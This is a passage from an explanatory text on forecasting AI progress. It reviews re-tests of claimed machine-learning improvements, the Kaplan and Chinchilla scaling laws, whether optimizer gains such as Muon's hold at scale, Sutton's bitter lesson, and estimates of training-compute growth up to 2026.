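In 2017, several new recurrent networks appeared to model language better than the LSTM. Melis, Dyer and Blunsom (2017), in *On the State of the Art of Evaluation in Neural Language Models*, compared LSTMs with two of them, the recurrent highway network and a design that another team had found by automated search. They tuned all three with the same automatic method, which took thousands of training runs. They measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely words the model is choosing between, so lower is better. On a standard set of newspaper text, the best earlier LSTM in their comparison had scored 69.0, behind the highway network's 65.4 and the searched design's 62.4. With equal tuning, the LSTM scored 58.3, the searched design 59.7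 and the highway network 62.2. The LSTM also won on a second data set, and the three were close on a third. Melis and his co-authors suspected that the highway network's inventors had tuned it more than earlier researchers had tuned their LSTMs, which is hard to avoid when developing a new method.

Tuning mattered just as much for GANs. Lucic and colleagues re-tested five later alternatives to the original training objectives and found none that consistently beat the original. They used the same network for all of them and searched at random for good hyperparameters. This search made the experiments so large that repeating them would take nearly seven years on a single GPU. Which GAN scored best could depend on how many settings the researchers tried, so when a paper reports only its best score, that score may mostly reflect how long the researchers searched.

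Metric learning trains a network to place similar images close together, which is useful for image search and face recognition. Many papers claimed to have more than doubled the accuracy of the contrastive loss, a training objective from 2006. In *A Metric Learning Reality Check*, Musgrave, Belongie and Lim (2020) tuned 14 methods in the same way and trained each one ten times with its best settings. They found that accuracy had hardly improved in 13 years. On photographs of birds, the contrastive loss found a correct match 68.1 percent of the time, which was better than any of the 12 newer methods. On cars, the best newer method scored 85.5 percent, compared with 81.8 percent for the contrastive loss.

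The claimed gains came partly from comparisons with scores that were too low for the older methods. A 2016 paper had apparently tested those methods with a poor implementation, which used only a small part of the information in each batch of images and set one parameter about ten times too high. Later papers kept copying its scores. Some also used a better underlying network than the methods they were compared with. Replacing one common network with another raised accuracy on the bird images from 41 to 51 percent before any metric learning. Most papers also used the test set to decide when to stop training, which lets chance fluctuations raise a method's score.

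The results for recommender systems, which predict what a user will want to buy or watch, were even worse. *A Troubling Analysis of Reproducibility and Progress in Recommender Systems Research* (Ferrari Dacrema, Boglio and colleagues, 2019) covered 26 relevant papers on neural networks from leading conferences between 2015 and 2018. The team could rerun only 12 of them with reasonable effort, even after writing to their authors. Simple, long-known methods, such as recommending what similar users liked, beat eight of the 12. When the team added other established methods that don't use neural networks, only one of the 12 was still clearly better, and only on one data set. The success rate across all 26 papers would therefore be between 4 percent, if none of the 14 that couldn't be rerun were sound, and 58 percent, if all of them were.

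In 2020, the main conference on recommender systems created a track for papers that repeat earlier work. *Reproducibility in Recommender Systems* (2026) examined the 51 papers the track had accepted by 2025. Said and Bellogín concluded that the track had improved transparency, but the papers kept using a narrow range of data sets and algorithms and often extended old experiments instead of strictly repeating them.

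Sometimes published results are too inconsistent to yield any success rate. Pruning makes a neural network smaller by removing parameters. In *What is the State of Neural Network Pruning?*, Blalock, Gonzalez Ortiz and colleagues (2020) collected 81 papers on pruning and found results for 195 combinations of data set and network. Even the most common combination appeared in only 22 papers. More than a quarter of the papers compared their method with no other pruning method, and another quarter compared it with just one. Many papers had shown that pruning can shrink a network considerably with little loss of accuracy, so the general claim that it works held up well. But nobody could tell which of the dozens of pruning methods was best, or how much the methods had improved over three decades.

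*There Are No Champions in Supervised Long-Term Time Series Forecasting*, which first appeared as a preprint in 2025, compared eight models that forecast quantities far ahead. The study used 14 data sets and trained about 5,000 networks to tune the models. No model was best overall, even though papers in the field regularly claim that their model beats all earlier ones.

Re-tests can also understate an improvement. Several studies found that adding a large language model to a forecasting system made little difference. *Rethinking the Role of LLMs in Time Series Forecasting* (Qiu, Tong and colleagues, 2026) argues that these studies were too limited. In its tests, which covered 8 billion observations and 17 forecasting scenarios, language models did help.

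| Field | Re-test | Claims tested | Claims upheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformers, to 2021 | Narang and colleagues | More than 40 | About 5 |
| Transformers, to 2026 | Zhao and colleagues | 19 | 2 after correction, 1 of which trained at 3 billion parameters |
| LSTM rivals | Melis and colleagues | 2 | 0 |
| GANs | Lucic and colleagues | 5 | 0 consistently |
| Metric learning | Musgrave and colleagues | 12 | 0 at anything like the claimed size |
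| Recommenders | Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues | 12 | 1, on one data set |
| Pruning | Blalock and colleagues | 81 papers | Impossible to count |
| Time-series forecasting | *There Are No Champions in Supervised Long-Term Time Series Forecasting* | 8 models | No overall winner |

Zhao and colleagues estimated the figure of about five for 2021. The 2021 paper doesn't give a total, and the number depends on how large a gain must be to count.

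### What these success rates measure

Where a count is possible, the share of claims upheld ranges from none to about one in eight. This base rate applies to claims that a new variant of an existing method beats a well-tuned older version, when the only evidence comes from the variant's inventors. A forecaster could reasonably start from these odds when a new paper announces a better form of attention. A method that has already passed an independent re-test, as gated linear units had by 2021, deserves much better odds.

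A field can keep improving quickly even if most of its claimed improvements fail when re-tested under equal conditions. In metric learning, the accuracy of the best systems did rise, mainly because the underlying networks got better. Blalock and colleagues similarly found that switching to a better network usually helped more than pruning an old one. The number of new methods published in a field is therefore a poor measure of its progress.

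Claims of this kind may hold up more often than the re-tests suggest, because researchers tend to re-test a field when they already suspect a problem. Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues, for example, began by citing several earlier signs that neural recommenders were not as good as they seemed. A re-test that finds nothing wrong is also less interesting to publish. But most re-tests leave out methods whose code is missing or doesn't run, and claims about those methods may be less reliable than average.

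The success rate also depends on how success is defined. In the main comparison by Musgrave and colleagues, none of the 12 newer methods beat the contrastive loss by any margin on birds, but 8 did on cars and 9 did on products from online shops. The success rate therefore ranges from zero to 75 percent, depending on the data set. It is zero if a method must win on all three data sets, or if its gain must be as large as the original papers claimed.

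Small gains are especially hard to judge. In the 2026 Transformer study, a change had to raise average accuracy by about 0.6 points to pass the corrected test. Ten changes that each added 0.2 points would all have failed, yet together they could have added 2 points if their benefits added up. Large developers can afford enough runs to detect such gains, and may benefit from changes that look useless in a published re-test. The re-tests also used small models, so they don't show whether a gain would grow or shrink with model size, as the optimizer gains did.

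### Why so many weak claims get published

In *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship*, Lipton and Steinhardt (2018) describe how the review process encourages these mistakes. Reviewers value technical novelty, so a paper with a complicated new network has a better chance of acceptance than one that gets the same result by careful tuning or cleaning up the data. Authors therefore tend to emphasize the new design. Many papers also introduce several changes at once without an ablation study, in which researchers remove one change at a time to see which matter. Lipton and Steinhardt cite the LSTM re-test as an example and suggest that researchers might have learned more from the details of the tuning than from the new designs.

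They offer several possible causes, which they label as speculation. The field had been growing rapidly since about 2012, so there were more papers for each experienced reviewer. Newer reviewers may be more likely to demand a novel design. Conferences usually review a paper only once, so a reviewer who rejects a flawed paper with strong results can't be sure that the authors will fix it before submitting it elsewhere. Press coverage and investors' money add to the rewards for an impressive claim.

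A comparison can be misleading even if nobody is dishonest. A researcher who spends six months on a new method will naturally try many settings for it and few for the old one. The researcher will keep working on the new method if it loses and write a paper if it wins, so the published results come mostly from comparisons in which the new method got more attention or had better luck.

Lipton and Steinhardt also present the case against stricter standards. More careful experiments take time, and demanding them could discourage unusual ideas. Researchers may make faster progress overall by publishing quickly and correcting errors later. Their example is the 2012 paper on AlexNet, which introduced several techniques together without testing them separately. Researchers later found that some were unnecessary, but the paper's main result held up.

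## Which gains hold as models grow

Most of the re-tests compared methods at a single model size, usually a small one. Gains matter most in the largest models, but developers can usually afford to train those only once, so they choose a design and its settings by extrapolating from small experiments. A gain measured on a small model may shrink, hold steady or increase as models grow, and the best way to find out is to repeat the experiment at several sizes.

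### A scaling law with numbers

The simple scaling law, error = a × C^(−b), treats compute as one quantity, but a developer can spend it on a larger model or on more training text. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, used a formula that separates the two:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here L is the loss, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain with an unlimited model and unlimited data, because nobody can predict text perfectly. The other two terms are penalties for limited size and limited data. Training takes about 6 × N × D operations, so with a fixed amount of compute, doubling the model's size halves the number of tokens it can train on.

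*Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) estimates the constants as E = 1.817, A = 482, α = 0.348, B = 2,085 and β = 0.366. The table applies its formula to DeepMind's Gopher and Chinchilla and to a hypothetical smaller model, all using roughly the same compute.

| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Size penalty | Data penalty | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 0.050 | 0.132 | 2.000 |
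| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.081 | 0.075 | 1.974 |
| Imaginary model | 17.5 billion | 5.6 trillion | 0.132 | 0.045 | 1.994 |

Gopher's data penalty is more than twice its size penalty, which means the model was too large for the amount of text it learned from. By this formula, DeepMind could have matched Gopher's loss with about half the compute by training a smaller model on more text. The saving is this large, even though the difference in loss between Gopher and Chinchilla is small, because loss falls so slowly as compute grows.

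### Two recipes for spending compute

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues at OpenAI published the best-known early scaling laws for language models in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020). They trained Transformers ranging from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion, not counting the embeddings (the tables that turn tokens into lists of numbers). Loss fell along smooth power laws as size, data and compute increased. With ample data, doubling the number of parameters reduced the loss by about 5 percent. The shape of the network, such as its depth relative to its width, made little difference.

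Hoffmann and colleagues also found that loss fell predictably, but they disagreed with Kaplan and colleagues about how to split compute between model size and data. Kaplan and colleagues found that the best model size grows as C^0.73 and the amount of data as C^0.27, where C is compute. Hoffmann and colleagues put both exponents at about 0.5. With ten times the compute, the first recipe makes the model about 5.5 times larger and uses 1.8 times as much text, while the second increases both about 3.2 times. With a thousand times the compute, the first recipe's model is nearly five times as large as the second's.

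Developers mostly followed the first recipe. GPT-3, Gopher and Megatron-Turing NLG had 175 to 530 billion parameters, but each trained on only about 300 billion tokens. After training more than 400 models with up to 16 billion parameters, Hoffmann and colleagues predicted that a model a quarter of Gopher's size, trained on more tokens with the same compute, would perform better. They trained Chinchilla to test this, and it scored 67.6 percent on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, compared with 60.0 percent for Gopher. Chinchilla did better in 51 subjects and worse in four.

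This was a strong test because the prediction came before the result and concerned a model more than four times as large as any used to make the prediction. However, Hoffmann and colleagues pointed out that it was only one comparison at that scale. Loss kept falling predictably as models grew, but the recipe that developers had derived from this pattern lasted about two years.

The 2020 formula relating loss to compute needed a correction because it has no floor, although Kaplan and colleagues noted that progress must eventually level off. For a thousand times Chinchilla's compute, it predicts a 29 percent fall in loss. With the floor that Besiroglu and colleagues estimated, the fall would be about 6 percent. Formulas that agree closely over the range of an experiment can still differ greatly when extrapolated far beyond it.

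### Why the recipes differed

Hoffmann and colleagues suspected the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the parameters. Engineers usually lower it gradually during training. Kaplan and colleagues had used the same long schedule for every run, so a model stopped early still had a high learning rate and a worse loss than it could have had.

Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024) tested this explanation in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* and found that it accounted for very little. They reproduced the 2020 result with models of 5 million to 901 million parameters and then corrected one thing at a time. The table shows their estimates on one of two data sets.

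| Setup | Exponent for model size | Growth in model size for 10 times the compute |
|---|---|---|
| Close copy of the 2020 setup | 0.84 | 6.8 times |
| Last layer's compute included | 0.71 | 5.1 times |
| Warmup shortened for small models | 0.60 | 4.0 times |
| Learning-rate schedule matched to each run | 0.57 | 3.7 times |
| Optimizer settings tuned for each size, constant learning rate | 0.50 | 3.1 times |

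The first correction is to count the compute used by the last layer, which turns the network's output into a probability for every possible token. Leaving it out understated the compute by roughly 10 percent for the larger models but by as much as 90 percent for the smallest. The second correction concerns warmup, the period at the start of training when the learning rate rises from near zero. In the 2020 setup, warmup lasted for about 1.6 billion tokens, by which point many small models should already have finished training. Small models needed extra text to get past warmup, so they seemed to need more data than they did. This made the best amount of data appear to grow slowly with compute and the best model size quickly.

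Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, attribute more of the discrepancy to how Kaplan and colleagues counted parameters. They took Hoffmann and colleagues' formula, left embeddings out of the parameter count, and simulated training runs at the small model sizes used in 2020. The resulting exponent was 0.74 to 0.78, although the formula itself implied about 0.5. They also trained five very small models and found an exponent of 0.49 when they counted all parameters and 0.74 when they excluded embeddings.

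These two explanations disagree partly because they start from different figures. Kaplan and colleagues first measured an exponent of 0.88, then reduced it to 0.73 by correcting for batch size, the amount of text the model processes before each adjustment. Porian and colleagues mostly set out to explain the higher figure, and Pearce and Song the lower one. Both teams concluded that the learning-rate schedule was not the main cause.

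All the errors they identified were worst in small models. An error of the same proportion at every size would have shifted the whole line without changing its slope. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025) showed this in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* by deliberately corrupting the parameter counts in the 2022 data. Multiplying every count by the same number left the exponents almost unchanged. Adding or subtracting a fixed number, which matters much more for small models, moved one exponent from about 0.35 to as low as 0.20 or as high as 0.48. When extrapolating from small experiments, the most worrying errors are therefore those whose proportion changes with model size.

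### How well the second recipe has held up

The 2022 Chinchilla recipe is usually summarized as 20 training tokens per parameter. Later checks have mostly supported it, even though the original paper contained mistakes. One of the paper's three estimation methods implied about 70 tokens per parameter at Chinchilla's scale. Besiroglu and colleagues reconstructed 240 data points from a chart in the paper and found that the fitting program had stopped too early. The same fault had produced error ranges so narrow that justifying them would have taken about 600,000 training runs. After the correction, this method also gave about 20. Schaeffer and colleagues found that the reported parameter counts differed by up to 15 percent from those given by a standard formula, but the ratio stayed near 20 whichever counts they used.

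These checks mostly reuse the original data, so they can't show whether the ratio applies to other data or much larger models. Besiroglu and colleagues cite work in which better data favored fewer tokens per parameter. *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (2026) found systematic biases in the most popular of the three methods, which fits a parabola to the losses of different-sized models trained with equal compute. *(Mis)Fitting* (2025) surveyed more than 50 papers on scaling laws and reported that differences in training, evaluation and curve fitting could significantly change the conclusions. Many of the papers left out details needed to repeat the work.

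Predictions also get worse the further they go beyond the fitted range. In four comparisons in *Skaling* (2026), the 2022 formula's errors were three to seven times as large in the furthest extrapolations as within the fitted range. In one comparison with full data, a new formula cut the errors within the range by about half, but reduced the error of the furthest extrapolation only from 2.46 to 2.32.

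Developers have moved away from 20 tokens per parameter because the ratio ignores the cost of running the model. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that they deliberately train small models far beyond it. The imaginary model in the first table, for example, has 320 tokens per parameter. A model with the ideal ratio would reach about the same predicted loss with half the training compute, but it would have around 50 billion parameters, about three times as many. The law can still be right even though its best-known recommendation no longer suits the people using it.

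### Gains that grow with scale

Testing methods at several sizes makes it possible to compare how quickly they improve with compute, as well as how well they perform at each size. If one method starts behind but improves faster, it eventually overtakes the other, and results from small models alone are misleading. Yi Tay and colleagues at Google tested this in 2022 with ten network designs, including the Transformer, and found that the best design changed with size. The ordinary Transformer was often not the best at a given size, but it had the best scaling behavior overall. *An Overview of Large Language Models for Statisticians* (2025) notes that the fitted scaling coefficients varied significantly between designs.

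This makes it harder to measure algorithmic progress, which means reaching the same performance with less compute. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) used data on 230 published models to estimate that better algorithms had cut the compute needed for a given loss roughly 20,000-fold in nine years. It attributed a roughly sevenfold reduction to the Transformer, which is about 20 percent of the total on a logarithmic scale, or nearly two years of progress. Such estimates usually assume that a better algorithm saves the same proportion of compute at every size.

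*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) tested individual innovations on small models and could account for less than a tenfold gain. Adding estimates from other papers brought the total to under 100-fold, far short of the published figure. Most of the missing gain seems to come from scale. The Transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew from 7.9-fold to 29-fold as compute increased, while the Adam optimizer's advantage over an older method stayed roughly constant. Switching from the 2020 recipe to the 2022 one also saves more at larger scales, because the two recipes differ more there. Extrapolated to the largest models, the combined gain was about 7,000-fold, mostly from replacing LSTMs with Transformers.

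An advantage that triples with each hundredfold increase in compute grows 27-fold over a millionfold increase. But the estimate of 7,000 extrapolates slopes from small experiments to far larger scales, which is how the 2020 recipe went wrong. If the settings suited small LSTMs better than large ones, for instance, the Transformer's advantage would appear to grow faster than it does.

The headline figure greatly overstates how fast algorithms have improved for someone training small models. At the frontier, some of the gain credited to algorithms appeared only because developers kept using more compute. If compute stopped growing, part of the algorithmic progress would probably stop too, although forecasts often treat the two as separate trends that multiply together.

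### Optimizers that seemed to fade

The gain from the optimizer Muon appeared to shrink as models grew. AdamW adjusts each parameter largely according to its own gradient history. Muon rescales the update to a whole matrix of parameters so that it is about equally strong in every direction, which keeps a few directions from dominating.

*Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* lists ten new optimizers whose inventors had claimed speedups over AdamW, eight of them twofold. Much of the claimed speedup came from weak baselines, because changing just the learning rate in a widely copied AdamW setup could make training twice as fast. Wen and his co-authors measured the real speedup by fitting a curve to AdamW's loss, finding how many tokens AdamW would need to match another optimizer's loss, and dividing by the number that optimizer had used. No speedup exceeded about 1.4 times,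 and at 1.2 billion parameters speedups fell to 1.1 times. Muon's loss at that size was still lower than AdamW's, but its average score on ten tasks was 66.98 percent, against 67.15 percent for AdamW. When extended to 7 billion parameters, the fitted curves put Muon slightly behind AdamW.

*Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales* (Qiu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) offers another explanation for the decline. Researchers can't tune everything on a large model, so they carry settings over from small ones, and the usual rules for doing this were developed for other optimizers. Qiu and colleagues derived rules for Muon and two similar optimizers. They also used weaker weight decay, which shrinks the parameters slightly at each step, in wider networks. With these rules, the speedup stayed near 1.4 times from 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters,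 whereas with incorrect rules it quickly vanished as models grew.

They also show why such comparisons are sensitive to small errors. If loss falls as C^(−0.05), a 2 percent difference in loss corresponds to a roughly 40 percent difference in compute, so a slightly poor setting for the largest model is enough to hide a real speedup or create a false one.

In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II*, Wen, Dang and colleagues (2026) then proposed their own fix, Hyperball, which can be added to any optimizer. It replaces weight decay with a rule that holds constant the overall size of each matrix and of each update to it. At 1.2 billion parameters, Muon with Hyperball had a speedup of 20 to 30 percent, compared with about 10 percent for ordinary Muon. At 8 billion parameters, close to the size at which the earlier curves had predicted Muon would fall behind, Muon with Hyperball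 had a final loss 0.04 lower than AdamW's. This doesn't directly refute the earlier prediction, because the team chose the settings for both runs by hand and tested a modified Muon.

Whether a gain holds may depend less on the length of training than on the size of the model. In *Optimizer Memory Schedules for Outscaling the Overtraining Axis* (2026), AdamW needed 1.4 to 1.7 times as many tokens as Muon to reach the same loss, and Muon's advantage stayed roughly constant as training went further past 20 tokens per parameter.

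Several developers have adopted Muon for very large models. Examples include Kimi K2, with a trillion parameters, and GLM-5, with 744 billion, according to the developers of PyTorch, a widely used machine learning library. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) gives faster convergence and more stable training as the reasons for using Muon in most of the network, with AdamW for the rest. Muon also needs less memory, about 9 percent less in PyTorch's example. Adoption shows that companies find Muon worth using, but they haven't published equally tuned AdamW runs at the same size, so the speedup in a trillion-parameter model is unknown.

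Muon's gain is probably real but smaller than its inventors claimed. The evidence that the gain shrinks as models grow has weakened considerably since 2025. The mistake behind the apparent decline resembles the one in the 2020 scaling laws. In both cases, the settings suited some model sizes better than others, which changed the slope of the trend.

### From lower loss to better performance

A smooth fall in a language model's loss doesn't guarantee smooth progress on any particular task. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) gathered existing data on how task performance changes as loss falls. After a suitable transformation, a straight line fitted the relationship closely in only 39 percent of cases. Apparently harmless changes to the experiment could also completely alter the trend.

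Models may still have improved in the other 61 percent. Some tasks show no progress until the model reaches a certain size, while others get worse with scale, or get worse and then better. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) notes that a better metric can remove some, but not all, of this irregularity. It also cites evidence that loss tracks ability closely across model sizes, designs and settings, as long as the training data stays the same. Developers often change their data, which seriously limits the use of loss to compare models from different companies or years.

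Ethan Caballero and colleagues proposed a more flexible formula in *Broken Neural Scaling Laws* (2022). With one break, it is

y = a + b·x^(−c) × (1 + (x/d)^(1/f))^(−g·f)

where y is the error and x is the compute, data or model size. Well below x = d, the error above the floor a falls with an exponent of c. Well above it, the exponent is c + g. The constant f determines how gradual the change is, and more breaks can be added in the same way. The formula fitted many curves that an ordinary power law could not, including some that went up before coming down.

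However, a flexible formula fits past data more easily, and this one can't predict a sharp break from points that all lie well before it. The small runs might fit a single power law perfectly whether or not a break lies ahead. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook-style account of deep learning theory, therefore advises treating a scaling law as a local model of the data rather than a universal theorem.

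### Reinforcement learning

The laws described so far concern pretraining. Researchers have had less time to test those for reinforcement learning. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) concludes that two commonly used laws each closely approximate the results over a limited range of compute: a log-linear law, which is a straight line on a logarithmic scale, and a log-sigmoid law, which is an S-curve.

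The two laws make very different predictions outside that range. Suppose a model's score follows an S-curve and is now at 50 percent, halfway to its limit of 100 percent. In a standard S-curve where each step is a tenfold increase in compute, the next step takes the score to 73 percent, while a straight line with the same slope at the midpoint gives 75 percent. Few experiments could detect that difference. Two steps later, the S-curve gives 95 percent and the straight line gives 125 percent, which is impossible.

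The paper also derives the two laws from a simplified theory, in which the model trains on a single problem and its skill at carrying out each strategy has stopped changing. In this theory, training changes only how often the model picks a strategy that works, so the gains reach a limit when it always does. Real training uses many problems and may also teach new skills, so the limit could be much further away. A good fit to one stage of reinforcement learning is therefore weak evidence of how long the gains will continue.

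### The bitter lesson

In his March 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*, the reinforcement learning pioneer Richard Sutton argued that researchers repeatedly build their own knowledge of a subject into AI systems, which helps at first, but that these systems later lose to general methods that make better use of growing compute. The general methods he had in mind were search and learning, and his examples were chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision.

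Sutton's examples fit his hypothesis well. In 1997, the chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion mainly through massive search, and in computer vision, deep networks replaced hand-designed features. Counts of papers show the same broad change from hand-written rules to learning from data. The years since 2019 are a fairer test, because Sutton couldn't have chosen his hypothesis to fit them. In that time, general-purpose language models, trained with far more compute, have overtaken specialized systems on many language tasks.

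There are also counterexamples. Genetic algorithms are general and can use almost unlimited compute, but they have declined as a research topic. Convolutional networks led computer vision for most of a decade partly because people had built in the knowledge that an object looks much the same wherever it appears in an image. The roboticist Rodney Brooks made this point in a reply to Sutton soon after the essay appeared. Chinchilla beat Gopher with about the same compute because its developers better understood how to use it.

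Defenders of Sutton's lesson can answer most of these cases. Genetic algorithms use compute less efficiently than training that calculates which way to adjust each parameter, and Transformers challenged convolutional networks once researchers had enough images and compute. But the lesson is easy to fit to results after the fact, because nearly every successful method combines learning with some human design. A supporter can credit the learning when a method succeeds and blame the design when it fails. Sutton also set no time limit. A researcher who ignored convolutional networks in 2012 because something more general would eventually replace them would have been proved right much too late for the prediction to be useful.

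The hypothesis is more useful as a claim about how a method's advantage changes with compute. A method whose advantage grows in properly tuned tests at several sizes is likely to outlast one whose advantage shrinks. The Transformer's win over the LSTM fits this version. So far xLSTM does not, because its published tests show it improving relative to the Transformer as models grow, yet the leading open models don't use it. Developers may adopt it later, or its advantage may disappear in larger tests, as the 2020 recipe's did.

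## The growth of training compute since 2010

Forecasters often treat training compute as the most dependable trend in AI. It is measured in operations, so training runs from different decades are easier to compare than benchmark scores. Training AlexNet took about 5 × 10^17 operations in 2012, and the largest known run of 2026 took nearly 10^27, an increase of about 4.6-fold a year. But published estimates of the growth rate have ranged from about twofold a year to more than tenfold, and the trend described by the first well-known estimate stopped holding almost immediately.

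### The 2018 estimate

OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018) reported that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012. It had grown 300,000-fold between AlexNet and AlphaGo Zero, a Go-playing program from October 2017.

OpenAI's researchers estimated training compute in two ways. When a paper gave enough detail, they counted the operations needed for each training example and multiplied by the number of examples. Otherwise, they multiplied the number of chips by their speed, the training time and an assumed utilization rate, typically a third. For AlexNet, the two methods differed by about 7 percent. The researchers aimed to be correct within a factor of two or three, which is small compared with the 300,000-fold growth they reported, so the measurements were probably sound.

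OpenAI warned that cost would eventually limit the number of chips and physics would limit their efficiency, but thought it would be a mistake to be confident that growth in training compute would stop soon. The largest runs at the time used hardware costing a few million dollars, while the world spent about $1 trillion a year on hardware.

Training compute had less room to keep growing at this rate than it might seem from those figures. Doubling every 3.4 months means growing 11.5-fold a year. Even if chips delivered 50 percent more computing per dollar each year, spending on the largest run would have to rise 7.7-fold annually to sustain that growth. Starting from $5 million, it would reach $1 trillion in six years.

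Growth in training compute at the frontier nearly stopped. GPT-3, the largest model of 2020, used only 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero, according to a 2021 analysis by Alex Lyzhov. At the growth rate estimated in 2018, it would have used more than 500 times as much.

### Why the first slope did not last

*Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) covers 123 notable systems from 1952 to 2022, compared with 15 in OpenAI's original analysis. Over roughly the same period as OpenAI's, the larger data set gave a doubling time of 3.7 months. OpenAI's estimate was therefore about right for that period, but the period was unusual at both its start and its end.

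In the early 2010s, researchers were using very little of the hardware they could have bought. AlexNet's developers trained it on two gaming GPUs in less than a week. By late 2016, Google researchers were running one experiment on 800 GPUs for four weeks. Epoch AI suggests that there was a "compute overhang" until about 2018, meaning that experiments were small relative to the available hardware and could grow quickly until they needed large dedicated clusters. This explanation is plausible, but Epoch AI isn't confident in it.

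AlphaGo Zero cost an estimated $35 million to train, while GPT-3 cost about $4.6 million almost three years later. AlphaGo Zero and a related program, AlphaGo Master, used more than ten times as much compute as anything before them, and Epoch AI found no other model of similar scale until Google's chatbot Meena in 2020. AlphaGo Zero is such an outlier that a trend line ending there will be too steep.

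Language models later went through a similar phase of catching up. Training compute for notable language models grew 9.5-fold a year from June 2017 to May 2024, but growth for the largest ones slowed to about fivefold a year after mid-2020, when they had caught up with the largest models of other kinds. Rapid growth from a small base can therefore be a sign that a trend will not last, because once a field has caught up, its compute can grow only as fast as budgets and chip supply allow.

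### The rates in a common unit

A doubling time of d months means growth by a factor of 2^(12/d) a year. The table converts the main estimates to annual growth factors and shows how much compute would grow over five years at each rate.

| Source | What it covers | Doubling time | Growth per year | Growth in five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sevilla and colleagues | Notable models, 1952–2010 | 21.3 months | 1.5-fold | 7-fold |
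| OpenAI | Largest runs, 2012–2017 | 3.4 months | 11.5-fold | 205,000-fold |
| Sevilla and colleagues | Notable models, 2010–2022 | 5.6 months | 4.4-fold | 1,700-fold |
| Sevilla and colleagues | Large-scale models, 2015–2022 | 9.9 months | 2.3-fold | 67-fold |
| Epoch AI | Notable models, 2010–May 2024 | 5.9 months | 4.1-fold | 1,200-fold |
| Epoch AI | Top five language models, since 2020 | 5.2 months | 5-fold | 3,100-fold |

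Sevilla and colleagues split recent models into two groups. In their account, the training compute of ordinary models kept doubling every five or six months, while companies with much larger budgets began a separate line of "large-scale" models in late 2015, whose compute started about a hundred times higher and grew more slowly. They chose the large-scale models by eye, then found a statistical threshold that matched, and said they were not confident in the distinction. They also warned that the slower growth might be noise, because the group had only 16 models.

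Epoch AI's 2024 update had three times as many compute estimates and dropped this division. It defined frontier models as those among the ten largest when they came out. It still found very different rates depending on the models and dates:

| Models | Period | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| All notable models | 2010 to June 2020 | 3.2-fold |
| Top ten | 2010 to June 2020 | 6.9-fold |
| Top ten | 2010 to May 2024 | 5.3-fold |
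| Top ten, without the two AlphaGo programs | 2018 to May 2024 | 4.2-fold |
| Top ten, with the two AlphaGo programs | 2018 to May 2024 | 3.3-fold |

Including two more programs in more than a decade of data lowers the recent growth rate from 4.2-fold to 3.3-fold. Epoch AI left them out because most of their compute went into simulating games to produce training data, which was unusual at the time. Reinforcement learning for reasoning models now also spends much of its compute generating answers to learn from, so the case for excluding AlphaGo Zero, one of the two programs, is weaker than it was.

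Epoch AI summarized the growth in training compute as four to five times a year. It checked this rate by extrapolating from GPT-3 to GPT-4's release in March 2023, which gave 1 to 3 × 10^25 operations. Its estimate of GPT-4's actual compute is 2 × 10^25. The check is partly circular, because GPT-4 was in the data used to calculate the rate. A forecaster in June 2020 would have had to choose between growth rates of 3.2 and 6.9 times a year, and would have been too low by a factor of 2.6 or too high by a factor of 3.3. Either forecast would still have been fairly good for one made nearly three years ahead.

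### The largest runs in late 2026

xAI's Grok 3, from February 2025, was the first model that Epoch AI estimated at more than 10^26 operations. Epoch AI estimates Grok 4, from July 2025, at about 5 × 10^26. The largest known run since then is OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, from September 2026. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, cites New York Times figures of nearly 10^27 operations for Astra, compared with 1.8 × 10^19 for GPT-1 in 2018. Astra was OpenAI's first run on more than 100,000 GPUs, according to PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest*, and the company plans to bring 400,000 online next.

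The growth rate for OpenAI's models also depends heavily on the starting date. Training compute grew about 8.6-fold a year from GPT-1 to GPT-6 Astra, but 3.6-fold a year when measured from GPT-3 and about threefold when measured from GPT-4.

Growth in frontier training compute shows signs of slowing. GPT-6 Astra used about twice as much compute as Grok 4 but came out 14 months later, which amounts to growth of only 1.8-fold a year. Epoch AI still estimates fivefold annual growth since 2020, with a 90 percent range of four to six, but a line fitted to six years of data is slow to show a change in the last year. Epoch AI also says that compute has grown about 10,000-fold since 2020, which is less than six years of fivefold annual growth would produce, so its fit may not fully reflect the runs of 2026.

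Two runs from different companies are weak evidence of a lasting slowdown. The record also barely changed between AlphaGo Zero and GPT-3, then rose more than a hundredfold in three and a half years. Larger runs may exist, since several leading developers don't publish their training compute.

This secrecy makes recent estimates less reliable than the ones from 2018. Epoch AI estimates that training Claude Opus 4 took 1.5 × 10^26 operations, but marks the figure as speculative, with a likely range of 0.5 to 2 × 10^26. Its estimate for Gemini Ultra relies partly on the model's benchmark scores. This is a reasonable way to estimate compute, but it makes the estimate partly circular as evidence that compute predicts benchmark scores.

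### Experiments, reinforcement learning and inference

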